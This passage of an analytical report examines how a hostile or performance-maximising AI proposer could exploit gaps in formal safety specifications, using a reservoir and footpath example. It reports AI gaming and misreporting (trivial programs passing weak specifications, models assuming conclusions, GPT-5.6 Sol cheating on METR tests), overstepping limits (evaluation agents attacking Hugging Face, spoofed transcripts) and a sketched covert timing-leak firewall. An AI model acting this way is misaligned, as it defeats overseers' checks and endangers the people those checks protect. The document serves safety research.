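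Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that disables random pieces of a verified program and checks whether the rest still passes verification. In IronFleet, the tool needed an average of 18 attempts to expose the missing requirement in one function, 377 in another and 8,015 in a third.

Lahiri wants the altered answers to resemble mistakes that people and AI systems make. This is sensible for finding ordinary errors, but a hostile proposer's plan needn't resemble any of them. Altering a record of levels and releases also won't reveal something the record omits, such as the fish downstream.

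Contradictory assumptions can also make every plan satisfy a specification. Suppose an assistant adds two claims from different reports to the reservoir's world model: that at least 0.2 metres flows in every hour, and that nothing flows in during one hour each summer. No sequence of inflows fits both claims. A rule has to be safe for every permitted sequence, and there are none, so even a rule that never opens the gate passes with a valid proof. Auditors can guard against this by asking for one example of a permitted sequence.

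Something like this seems to have happened in miniF2F. According to a Lean Zulip user (2025), DeepSeek-Prover-V2 "solved" one wrongly translated problem by exploiting the error in its statement. *ProofGate* argues that published scores mix up whether a proof is genuine, whether the formal statement matches the original problem, and whether the problem is vacuous. It offers software to check each of these, including a search for counterexamples to the statement.

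Users can also answer questions about what they meant. TiCoder, a system Lahiri helped to develop, has a language model write several versions of a program and looks for inputs on which they disagree. It then shows the user one of the results and asks if it is right. In a small study of 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgements about AI-written code rose from 40% to 84%, but none of the code came from an adversary. If one hostile AI wrote all the versions, it could make them agree on the harmful reading, and TiCoder would never ask the user about it. Using versions from unrelated AI systems would make this attack harder.

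ARIA's second thesis predicts that trust will concentrate in specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs, and the programme funds research on auditing them. The planned tools would bring up edge cases and hidden assumptions, and help people state half-formed or unspoken requirements. They would also record where each choice came from, so that an auditor could find out whether a person or an AI had decided to delete those three hours of inflow. Other teams are to study how the people affected can deliberate over which risks are acceptable. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and the thesis presents these as aims rather than results.

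An untrusted AI can safely help with some of this work, such as finding gaps in a specification. If it claims to have found a gap and supplies a harmful plan that satisfies the specification, people can examine the plan themselves, much as a checker examines a certificate. If it reports no gaps, it gives them nothing to examine. As with plans, people can ask several AI systems and need only one useful answer.

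## What can a hostile proposer do when the specification leaves something out?

Suppose every part of the trusted base works except the specification. A footpath runs beside the river below the dam, and any release above 2 metres an hour floods it. Nobody thought of the path when writing the specification, which requires only that the level stay between 2 and 10 metres.

A hostile proposer submits a rule that releases nothing while the level is below 9 metres and 4 metres an hour when it is at 9 or above. The certificate is the interval from 5 to 10 metres, and the verifier checks two cases:

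$$5 \le x < 9: \qquad u = 0, \qquad x + w \in [5, 10)$$

$$9 \le x \le 10: \qquad u = 4, \qquad x + w - 4 \in [5, 7]$$

Both ranges and the starting level of 5 metres lie in the interval. The verifier correctly accepts the rule, because the rule meets the specification. But every release is the most the gate can pass, which is twice what the path can take without flooding. If the river adds a steady half metre an hour, the gate opens every eight hours and the path floods three times a day.

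### The worst accepted plan

Write $H(\pi)$ for the true harm that plan $\pi$ would do, including harm that the specification omits. An adversarial proposer submits the plan in the accepted set $A$ with the largest $H$, so the only general bound on the harm is

$$H(\pi) \;\le\; \max_{\pi' \in A} H(\pi').$$

The operator can't safely rely on any smaller number, because some accepted plan would exceed it. A proposer of limited ability might not find that plan, but an operator who assumes nothing about the proposer can't count on this.

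The operator can't calculate the maximum either, because $H$ covers things that nobody has written down. Anyone who could write $H$ out in full would have put it in the specification. The bound is still useful for comparing proposers and for stating what a specification has to achieve.

How the proposer picks a plan from $A$ matters only if some plans in $A$ do intolerable harm, and then it can matter a great deal.

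### Three ways to pick a release rule

Suppose for now that a proposer has to use a simple rule that releases nothing below some threshold and a fixed amount at or above it, both in whole metres. The rule passes if the threshold is at most 9 metres and at least 2 metres more than the release. Twenty-two such rules pass. In the table, inflow is a steady half a metre an hour, and harm is measured by the water released each day in excess of 2 metres an hour.

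| Release | Thresholds that pass | Number of rules | Gate openings a day | Excess water a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 3 to 9 | 7 | 12 | 0 |
| 2 metres | 4 to 9 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 metres | 5 to 9 | 5 | 4 | 4 metres |
| 4 metres | 6 to 9 | 4 | 3 | 6 metres |

A proposer that picks one of the 22 rules at random causes an average of 2 metres of harm a day, while a hostile proposer picks a rule that releases 4 metres and causes 6 metres of harm a day.

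The harm done by a proposer that maximises task performance depends on the task. If the operator wants to reduce wear on the gate, the proposer picks a 4-metre release, as the hostile proposer does, because that needs the fewest openings. It does exactly as much harm as the hostile proposer, even if it doesn't know that the path exists. If the operator wants to store as much water as possible, the proposer picks a 1-metre release at a threshold of 9, and the path stays dry.

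Neither task involves the path, but fewer openings mean bigger releases, which flood the path. A performance maximiser therefore behaves much like a hostile proposer when causing harm that the specification leaves out improves performance, and when it optimises well enough to exploit this fully.

When proposers can use more complicated rules, the hostile one can again do more harm than one that only wants to spare the gate. A rule that counts hours could also release 4 metres at noon whenever the level is 6 or above. This can't take the level below 2, so the rule still passes, but it floods the path when people are most likely to be walking there. A proposer that only wanted to spare the gate would have no reason to add these openings.

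The random proposer may look fairly safe by comparison. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which random behaviour is safe and extraordinary competence causes catastrophe. In one example, a coding agent maintains the software for an energy grid. If it acted at random, it would struggle even to get a change accepted. A very capable agent told to reduce outages might loosen the sensor limits that trigger protective shutdowns, because the shutdowns count as outages, and then alter the simulator that tests its code.

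This is less comforting in a guaranteed-safe design, because the verifier has already removed the plans that fail through incompetence, so even a random plan from the accepted set is competent. Nine of the 22 rules above flood the path, although all 22 run a reservoir well.

### Why performance so often comes at the expense of what was omitted

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a robot whose goal covers only part of what a person wants. The person always wants more of each of $L$ attributes of the world, but the robot maximises a proxy that counts only $J < L$ of them. Because resources are limited, the robot can't keep raising every attribute at once.

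"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its proxy objective is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes, so it wouldn't have settled.

One example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of these four values, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality.

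Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 and the other two at 7, for a utility of 16. The system raises the first pair equally and lowers the second pair equally. Utility rises to 20 when all four reach 5, and anyone who stopped watching there would think the proxy was working. But the proxy can still grow, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are at zero. Utility is then about 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

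A second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss can grow without limit. Roughly, any change to the world, taken far enough, must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and some omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. If the omitted attributes can't fall far, the loss is limited.

This suggests that a proposer maximising performance within a specification can sacrifice an attribute only down to the limit in the clause that protects it, or down to the physical limit if no clause does. At the dam, the physical limit is the gate's capacity of 4 metres an hour. The result doesn't apply to every omission, because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that all the attributes compete for the same resources. Storing more water, for example, doesn't require flooding the path.

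Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a person who can watch the robot and, at intervals, change its proxy or switch it off. In the worst case, the robot gains a tiny amount of something in the proxy while destroying a huge amount of something outside it. The person's best policy is then to switch it off immediately and gain nothing. They call this "unsatisfying and unsurprising", and go on to assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it gives up an attribute the proxy omits only to gain one the proxy includes.

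The person can do better with an efficient robot. If the proxy counts the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use, small gains in the proxy are real gains. But the efficient robot resembles a proposer that maximises performance, and a hostile proposer is more like the worst-case robot, so a positive result about the efficient robot is no evidence about a hostile proposer.

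A guaranteed-safe design restricts even the worst-case proposer to plans in $A$. The operator needn't refuse all help from the proposer unless $A$ contains a plan as bad as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's worst case.

### Mending the reservoir's specification

When the operator learns about the path, the obvious repair is to add a clause:

$$\text{for all } t \ge 0: \quad u_t \le 2.$$

The 4-metre rule and the version with the noon release now both fail, whatever certificate comes with them. Of the 22 simple rules, 13 still pass. As long as the model is accurate, no accepted rule of any kind can flood the path, even if the proposer is hostile.

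But suppose a meadow further downstream floods after three consecutive hours of 2-metre releases, and nobody has thought of that either. The proposer can submit a rule that keeps the gate shut until the level reaches 9 metres, releases 2 metres an hour until the level is below 4 metres, and then shuts the gate again to refill.

While the reservoir fills, the level starts each hour below 9 metres, so it can't pass 10. While it drains, the gate opens only at 4 metres or above, so the level can't go below 2. No release exceeds 2 metres. The rule meets the new specification, but it floods the meadow every time the reservoir drains, because even with no inflow the level takes three hours to fall from 9 metres to 7, then 5, then 3.

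If a flooded meadow is as bad as a flooded path, the repair hasn't lowered the worst case. A new clause lowers the maximum of $H$ only if it removes every plan that does that much harm. Closing nine gaps out of ten might make a random proposer much safer but still leave a hostile one with a plan as bad as before. Marklund and colleagues argue similarly that a reward designer can usually patch any one failure after identifying it, but that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

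Adding a clause can't make the worst case worse, because it removes plans from $A$ and adds none, but it can lead to a worse outcome when the proposer maximises performance. The proposer that limits use of the gate used to open it three times a day, and under the new clause its best simple rule opens it six times. If each opening strands fish in the shallows, the new clause doubles the number of strandings.

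### A bad reward can be a good constraint

Most theory about imperfect objectives concerns systems that maximise a reward. A safety specification usually sets a condition that a plan either meets or fails, so some of those results don't apply.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy reward hackable if raising it could ever lower the true reward. Write $J$ for the expected reward of a policy. The pair is hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

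$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

They illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it favours cleaning the attic alone over cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth twice as much. Rewarding the bedroom as well makes the proxy unhackable, provided the robot either cleans a room or doesn't.

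The second proxy fails if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and is truly worth 1. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic nine times in ten scores 0.9 but is worth 1.9. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, a proxy is hackable unless it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. Restricting the set to policies that score nearly as high as possible on the proxy doesn't help. But for any finite set of policies, some useful unhackable proxy exists.

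The worst of these proxies can be turned into a constraint, "the robot must clean the attic". Every plan that meets it cleans at least one room. If the owner will accept one clean room, this constraint is good enough against any proposer, even though the corresponding reward is hackable. If the owner needs two, the constraint is incomplete, because a plan can satisfy it by cleaning only the attic.

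The impossibility result therefore doesn't carry over. A reward has to rank plans correctly because the system pursues every difference in score. A constraint has only to keep out the intolerable plans. If $h$ is the most harm that people will tolerate, it needs

$$A \subseteq \{\pi : H(\pi) \le h\},$$

and it can be a terrible guide to which of the remaining plans is best. (The theorems also cover only finite environments and rewards that depend on the current state and action, while Dalrymple and colleagues allow specifications that such rewards can't express.)

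Omitted quantities are still a problem under a pass-or-fail specification, which gives every plan in $A$ the same score. Such a score is unhackable within $A$ by Skalse and colleagues' definition, because no choice of plan in $A$ can raise it. But that protects people only from a proposer that is trying to raise the score, and a hostile proposer chooses among the accepted plans for its own reasons.

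A looser definition, from *Correlated Proxies* (2024), has the same limit. It starts from a proxy that tracks the true reward under some ordinary policy. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states it, the proxy is hackable if fully optimising it leaves people worse off than the ordinary policy did. That test is sensible for the proposer that wants to spare the gate, but it doesn't cover one that is optimising for harm.

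Marklund and colleagues have a result that looks more threatening. They put a lower limit on how much information about people's preferences a reward must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximise it. The limit is

$$\frac{1}{p} \times D \ \text{ bits},$$

where $p$ is the greatest chance that the agent could bring about any particular outcome it aimed for, averaged over the environments it might face. $D$ measures how far the acceptable level of performance is above what the agent would achieve by optimising a reward unrelated to people's wishes. If acceptable performance is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the agent would otherwise manage about 0.01, then $D$ is about 2.3. If $p$ is one in a million, the designer has to supply at least 2.3 million bits.

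One assumption behind this is that the values of different outcomes are independent, so the agent can't learn about one outcome's value from another's. Marklund and colleagues also treat groups of similar outcomes, but still assume that values in different groups are independent. In the reservoir case, the outcomes are related. If a 3-metre release floods the path, so does a 4-metre one, and a single short clause rules out every release that floods it.

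The result also concerns objectives that judge only outcomes, whereas a safety specification can restrict the plan itself. An operator who has safely run one rule for years, such as releasing 1 metre at 6 metres or above, could accept only that rule. Stating this restriction takes very little information, and no proposer could then do anything the operator hasn't already seen, but there would be no point in having a proposer. Constraints can be safe with far less information than rewards need, but only by ruling out most of what a clever proposer might contribute.

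### Goodhart's law with a pass mark

Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this can happen. Its basic set-up has the form of a specification. A regulator cares about a goal $G$ but can observe only a measure $M$, and permits every state where $M$ is at least some threshold $c$.

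In the regressional variant, the measure equals the goal plus random error, so states with a high measure tend to have a favourable error and be worse than they look. In the extremal variant, selection leads to states where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. At the reservoir, past rules may have kept the level in range with small releases, so a level in range was a good sign that the path was dry. The 4-metre rule is unlike those past rules. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says that "typical" outputs avoid this problem, but that optimising too hard leads away from what is typical.

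In the causal variant, someone intervenes on the measure and breaks its link with the goal. Perhaps the level used to stay in range because a careful operator managed it and also looked after the path. A rule that controls only the level can keep it in range without ensuring that anyone looks after the path.

In the adversarial variant, another agent with different aims exploits the regulator's choice of measure. The case closest to a hostile proposer is when the agent selects first, knowing how the regulator will select afterwards. In Manheim and Garrabrant's small model of this case, $X$ is the error in the regulator's measure, and the agent favours states where its own goal multiplied by $X$ is large. If the errors average zero, this doesn't advance the agent's goal over all states, because a large product can come from two negative numbers. But the regulator then keeps the states with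 a high measure, where $X$ is mostly positive. Among those states, a large product means that the agent is getting what it wants, so the regulator's selection helps the agent.

The harm from maximising a measure depends heavily on how often large errors occur. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the case $M = G + \xi$, where $M$ is the measure, $G$ is the goal and $\xi$ is the error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, optimising the measure does little damage. If very large errors are common enough relative to very large values of the goal, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the states with the highest measures, and optimising the measure further does harm.

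As with a verifier's error rate, rarity is no protection against a hostile proposer. What helps is a limit on the size of the error. If $\xi$ can never exceed $e$, then every state that passes has

$$G = M - \xi \;\ge\; c - e,$$

whoever chose it. An operator who knows $e$ can raise the threshold to leave a margin. Knowing the average error, or even its whole distribution, doesn't give this guarantee if the distribution has no upper limit.

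The same caution applies to experiments. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports regular patterns in how models over-optimise an imperfect reward. It warns that these patterns may stop holding once models can deliberately manipulate the proxy, which the models in its experiments could not do.

### A specification that a plan can fully satisfy

Dalrymple and colleagues require a fully satisfiable specification "to relieve optimisation pressure", so the score must have an upper limit, at least in theory.

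An upper limit on the score doesn't stop a proposer from seeking higher scores if plans can approach the limit but never reach it. Suppose the specification scored each release rule by the probability that the level stays in range. A proposer that wanted the highest score could go from 0.999 to 0.9999 and beyond, perhaps by increasingly extreme means. A pass mark of 0.999 would remove its reason to continue.

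This helps a good deal with a proposer that is only trying to pass, because once it has a rule that the verifier accepts, it gains nothing by searching for stranger ones. At the reservoir, under the original specification, it would submit the first rule it found that passed. If the order of its search is unrelated to the path, it does about as much harm as a random proposer, which averaged 2 metres a day among the simple rules. The requirement reduces the pressure towards extreme plans but doesn't direct the proposer to a harmless one.

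However, operators usually want the passing plan with the fewest gate openings or the lowest cost. Optimizing for such a performance measure brings the pressure back, unless the measure also has a pass mark.

With a hostile proposer, the requirement does nothing to reduce the worst case. Its problem is

$$\text{maximise } H(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi \in A.$$

A hostile proposer has to meet the specification before it can do harm. Beyond that, it gains nothing by satisfying the specification further, but it can gain a lot by choosing carefully among the plans that pass. So can a proposer with some unrelated aim. One that wanted the operator to depend on it might submit a rule too intricate for anyone else to maintain, even though a simple one would have passed. If the specification rewarded ever higher scores, such a proposer might have to give up some of its own aim to improve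 its score, but with a pass mark it only has to reach a known threshold.

### The standard that hostility sets

Assuming that the proposer is hostile changes what the people who write the specification have to justify, but it doesn't remove any plan from the accepted set.

If the proposer is hostile, every plan that meets the specification must also be tolerable. Specification writers cannot excuse a harmful plan on the grounds that it is rare, that no sensible engineer would suggest it, or that nobody would benefit from it. A single intolerable plan that would pass shows that the specification is incomplete, even if no proposer has ever submitted it.

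The specification must rule out every unsafe plan, but it may also reject some safe ones. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss "conservative" specifications, which aim to be sufficient for safety but not necessary. If the operator isn't sure when the path floods, a limit of 1.5 metres an hour would be enough. It would reject more safe plans, but that would only reduce performance.

People also have to decide how much harm is tolerable. The operator might reasonably leave the gap open if the worst that any accepted rule can do is make a footpath muddy. But if even one accepted rule could drown someone, the specification isn't good enough, however many of the others are harmless.

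## Do real AI systems look for such gaps?

Some AI systems already exploit gaps in a specification, and the best-documented cases come from programming. In these cases, the systems seem to have done so to get a reward or finish a task, and there is no sign of intent to cause harm.

### Programs that pass the check and miss the point

In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a small language model to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks each program against a formal specification. Each of the 618 training problems consisted of an English description, a specification and an empty program to fill in. The model earned 1 point if its program passed the verifier, 0.1 if the program only compiled, and nothing if the model altered the specification or switched off the verifier. On 265 other problems, its average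 score rose from 0.022 before training to a peak of 0.581.

Tan then read the model's programs for five of those 265 problems. In one, called Cowbell Packing, the specification required only that the answer not be negative, and a program that returned 0 for every input passed. In another, about the area of a farm, the specification contained a function that computed the answer, so the program only had to call it.

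The farm program gives the right answer, so it wouldn't harm its user. It is a problem only for people measuring how well a model can program. *WybeCoder* (2026) calls this "specification leakage" and finds it in *VERINA* (2025) and *CLEVER* (2025), two benchmarks for writing verified programs in Lean. The cowbell program is different because its specification is incomplete. The model had read the English description, but its reward didn't depend on following it.

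Five problems are too few to estimate a rate. Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate a wider set of 2,334 problems, and kept the 1,149 whose specifications seemed faithful and not too easy. A model trained on these peaked at 0.247 on new problems and fell to 0.097 by the end. But the filter also made the problems harder, so we can't tell from the drop how much of the first model's success came from weak specifications.

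Tan's problems came from a larger collection. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) used that collection to test ordinary language models without extra training. They read five randomly chosen successful programs for each programming language and each source of problems. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations from another language. The models were generally given only the specification, so when they gave a trivial answer to a weak one, nothing in their input showed that people wanted more.

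People write weak specifications too. Humans wrote the specifications in CLEVER, but *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) found arguably wrong ones in 80 of the benchmark's 161 problems, and English descriptions with more than one defensible reading in 13 others. Sosso and colleagues ran AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 on the whole benchmark and sent the findings to the CLEVER team, who accepted all of them. A wrong specification isn't always too weak, but an earlier automated test had flagged 18 of CLEVER's problems, 16 of them for requiring too little.

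The agents reported these faults instead of exploiting them, but they had been instructed to report them and had nothing to gain by keeping quiet.

Hidden tests measure more directly how often a specification misses what people wanted. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) built a system in which Claude Opus 4.7 writes the specification, the program and the proof. They then ran the verified programs on tests the system hadn't seen, and 11.5% of the programs failed on one set of problems and 14.8% on another. Some failures could come from faults in the tests or the tools, so these figures only approximate how often the specification was wrong.

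The same paper also reports that, in a copy of another team's system, the verifier accepted 99.1% of programs on one benchmark, but only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a proof tied to a property defined in the specification. These figures are mainly a warning against counting every accepted program as a success. The example in the prompt didn't state what the result should be, and neither did nearly 95% of the accepted programs, so the verifier had little to prove.

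AI-written specifications can also be fairly good. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) reports that its generator captured the intent of the description in 97.4% of 188 problems. Tests on random inputs caught two faulty specifications that an AI judge had passed.

These rates differ so much partly because the studies measure different things. A program can be correct despite a weak specification if its author tried to solve the problem as described. The share of weak specifications therefore indicates how many gaps a hostile proposer could exploit, while the share of failed tests indicates how often current systems go wrong.

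### What models do when they can't find a proof

In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) looked for cheating directly and found less of it than one might expect. They gave 303 logic problems in English to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, which had to translate the premises into Lean axioms and the conclusion into a theorem, then prove the theorem. Lean checks the proof but not the translation, so a model could cheat by adding a convenient axiom.

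In some runs, Kim and colleagues told the models which answer to prove, even when it was wrong, and hinted that a literal translation might not be enough. The models mostly reported failure when they couldn't prove the answer honestly. Kim and colleagues found no evidence of systematic cheating, though they warn that their methods could have missed some.

The results changed when the models had to write the axioms first and then find a proof without altering them. GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 runs. Kim and colleagues classified 105 of these cases and found that GPT-5 had assumed the conclusion in 59 of them. It tended to add axioms after earlier proof attempts had failed.

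DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed its axioms, but it sometimes mistranslated a premise at the start. On one problem, it wrote in its reasoning that one reading "would make the theorem trivial", and then chose that reading. On the same problem, GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully, failed to find a proof and assumed the conclusion, but reported its answer as uncertain.

In a guaranteed-safe design, GPT-5's extra axioms would have no effect, because the verifier uses its own world model and ignores any axioms the proposer adds. DeepSeek-R1's mistranslation would be more serious if the operator had also used DeepSeek-R1 to draft the specification. The proof would then be valid, and no comparison between stages would reveal the error.

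*QED* (2026) describes similar behaviour in a system that writes proofs for open mathematical problems. The system's models sometimes weakened a conclusion, or proved a special case and presented it as the original theorem. A verifier with a fixed specification would also catch this.

### Tests without proofs

In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. The tests consisted of over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

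METR found that the estimate depended heavily on how it scored the runs in which the model broke the rules or used a loophole. R&D World gives the three results:

| How METR scored cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | About 11.3 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 |
| As successes | Over 270 hours |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. (OpenAI reviewed and approved METR's post before publication.)

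A month later, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to noze's summary, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, 700 of about 1,200 agents that should have stayed isolated from one another joined the attack, apparently to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. They presumably wanted a better score.

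In a guaranteed-safe design, the verifier takes the place of the scorer. A proposer that has learned to aim at passing the check may also try to find out how the verifier works, and only the barriers around the proposer limit what it can do to find out.

An AI system can pass a check it should have failed without cheating. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that wrote all seven required tests but put them in a new file instead of the existing one the task specified. The automatic check passed the work anyway. The paper attributes the pass to a weak check and doesn't count it as reward hacking.

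None of these cases involves an AI getting a false claim past a sound verifier. METR's tasks and the July evaluation didn't require proofs. In Tan's case, a verifier that covers every input did check the model's work, and the cowbell program satisfied its specification. That program is the closest parallel to the hostile release rules at the reservoir, but it was only one line long, and anyone who read the specification could have seen the gap.

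A planner facing an audited specification would have to find a much subtler gap. These experiments don't measure how often current models could do that. Still, in half of CLEVER's specifications, agents found faults that the expert writers had missed, which suggests that finding a gap may not be the hard part.

### How training rewards the use of a gap

A model can learn to use gaps without anyone intending it, simply because the gap is the easiest way to earn the reward. Take a problem like Cowbell Packing. Suppose the model's attempts at the real algorithm pass the verifier 5% of the time and otherwise only compile, while a program that returns 0 always passes. Under Tan's scoring, the average rewards are

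$$\text{real attempt: } 0.05 \times 1 + 0.95 \times 0.1 = 0.145, \qquad \text{return 0: } 1.$$

Tan's training method generates eight programs for each problem and compares each score with the group's average. If one program returns 0 and the other seven are failed attempts at the algorithm, the average is about 0.21. Training then makes the program that returns 0 more likely and the failed attempts less likely.

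When a shortcut earns the same reward as a solution, a model has no incentive to solve the problem, even if it could do so every time. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the verifier checks only the last part of each answer, so correct answers and hacks receive equal rewards. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes a related failure in reasoning tasks, where models satisfy the verifier without doing the reasoning that the task was meant to require.

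In its first thesis, ARIA proposed using the verifier during training to block forbidden actions and supply counterexamples. Even if the verifier is sound, the proposer then learns from every refusal where the boundary lies. At the reservoir, a proposer might suggest releasing 4 metres an hour whenever the level is 5 metres or higher. The verifier rejects this and returns a case in which the level falls to 1 metre. The proposer raises the threshold to 6 metres, and the new rule passes. It has learned that the specification forbids draining the reservoir but allows the largest release the gate can make.

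A proposer that can read the specification could find this gap. Training can also make it tend to use the gap. If accepted rules also earn a bonus for opening the gate less often, training will favour 4-metre releases, which flood the path below the dam.

Researchers who train models against verifiers have started to penalise the crudest shortcuts. In *Re:Form* (2025), a model trained to write specifications for existing code earned its reward by writing weak ones that were trivially true, so the researchers added another reward to counter this. *SpecRL* (2026) gives no reward for vacuous specifications, because a model might otherwise learn to prefer them to useful ones that fail verification.

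Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, use an audit that overrides the verifier. It rejects any program that changes the specification or assumes what it was supposed to prove. They chose the rewards so that cheating never pays:

| What the model submits | Score |
|---|---|
| A verified program with the specification intact | 2 to 3 |
| An honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
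| A program that verifies only because the model altered the specification | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing | −1.5 |
| A proof that assumes what it should prove | −2 or less |

On new problems from one benchmark, the share of programs that passed verification rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. Ma and colleagues' audit is a good defence against a model that changes the problem it was given. But these tasks state the program's purpose only in the specification, so a program that exploits a weak specification, like the one that returns 0, would still earn the top score.

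davidad's claim that a trusted kernel is much harder to reward-hack than tests is consistent with all this, but the kernel can't enforce a requirement that people forgot to write down.

The demonstration that davidad favoured in 2025 was a formally verified firewall. ARIA quotes him as wanting to build one to protect internet connections between parts of systems such as power grids. For example, if its specification required only that no unauthorised message pass, a firewall that blocked every message would satisfy it, and a model trained against the kernel could easily learn to write one. Engineers would notice as soon as they switched it on, and would add a requirement that authorised messages get through.

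### Seeking a reward and seeking harm

A hostile author would instead write a firewall that blocks and passes exactly the messages it should, but varies the delays between them to leak secrets to an accomplice. If the specification doesn't mention timing, this firewall meets it too, and the engineers notice nothing wrong when they switch it on. A model that only pursues reward has no reason to write this firewall, because the extra work wouldn't increase its reward.

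Hidden tests easily catch a program that always returns 0, but would probably miss one that gives the right answer except on a few chosen inputs, so Vempaty and colleagues' figures mostly reflect ordinary failures.

On present evidence, AI systems are not usually hostile, so treating the proposer as hostile is a cautious assumption. An operator might therefore consider a weaker one, that the proposer will use any gap that helps with its task but won't seek harm for its own sake. This would save the people writing the specification a lot of work. If the task is to spare the gate, they would have to think about large releases, but not about releases timed for noon, when the path is busiest.

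AI developers' own alignment assessments could support this assumption. If a company has looked for hidden aims in a model and rates the risk of misalignment as low, the operator has some reason to think the model won't plant a timing leak in a firewall. Such evidence deserves some weight, particularly when choosing between two models.

A low rating is hard to base a guarantee on, because it is a judgement about how likely a model is to misbehave, based on the situations its developer examined. The operator needs to know what the model will do when it controls a dam or a power grid and has found a harmful plan that will pass the safety checks. A deceptive system might also behave well only in tests.

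The records behind an assessment can also be unreliable. noze reports that 7% of the transcripts examined after the July incident were spoofed, so investigators can't rely on the logs alone to learn what an agent did or why. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating prevented METR from determining how capable the model was, and measuring a model's aims is presumably harder.

Investigators also don't know enough about where such behaviour comes from. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent inquiries into incidents of this kind to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances, and whether the developer's remedies address the cause. A developer that can't answer these questions about one model has less basis for rating the next one confidently.

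An assessment also applies only to the version of the model that the developer assessed. ARIA's first thesis planned further training for frontier models. That training would come after the assessment and would reward passing the check, which is the pressure that produced the cowbell program. An operator that accepts plans from several AI systems would need a reliable assessment of the version of each one that it uses.

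Even if the weaker assumption is correct, it may not help much. In the reservoir case, the proposer whose goal was to spare the gate chose the same 4-metre releases as the hostile one. The assumption is most useful for deciding which gaps to close first, because any proposer that optimises well may use a gap that improves performance, whatever its aims.

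## How can the designs limit a hostile proposer inside an incomplete specification?

Nobody can be sure of having listed every harm, so some designs are meant to make omissions matter less. They can restrict how much a plan may change the world, which may exclude harms nobody thought of. They can also leave the proposer fewer acceptable plans to choose from. Most of these ideas come from davidad, who collected many in a 2023 post, *A list of core AI safety problems*. Some work only by changing the score a proposer is meant to maximise, which a hostile proposer may ignore.

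### Forbidding only catastrophe

davidad starts by asking less of the specification. Instead of trying to write down everything that people value, its authors would require that no catastrophe occurs, and add a few limited tasks such as supplying clean water. In 2022, davidad described the goal as a formal property that limits some of the worst outcomes and guarantees a minimum of good ones. For example, everyone would keep enough resources for at least their previous standard of living. He compared this to the law, which has reduced harm by drawing clear lines around things that definitely count as bad.

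He admits even "catastrophe" is hard to define, because someone has to connect the everyday concept to the physical mechanisms through which an AI could cause one. But there are fewer concepts to get right, and a correct definition works equally well against every proposer.

A hostile proposer will still do as much harm as the specification allows. If the reservoir's specification forbids only dam failure, a rule that floods the footpath passes as long as the dam holds. That may be acceptable if the people who wrote it knew about the path and decided to tolerate the floods, but it's worse if they mentioned only the dam because they couldn't think of anything else that might go wrong.

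The tasks are necessary because a ban on causing harm doesn't require a plan to do any good. davidad doesn't count failing to help as an impact, so a hostile proposer could submit a plan that delivers no water without breaking any rule.

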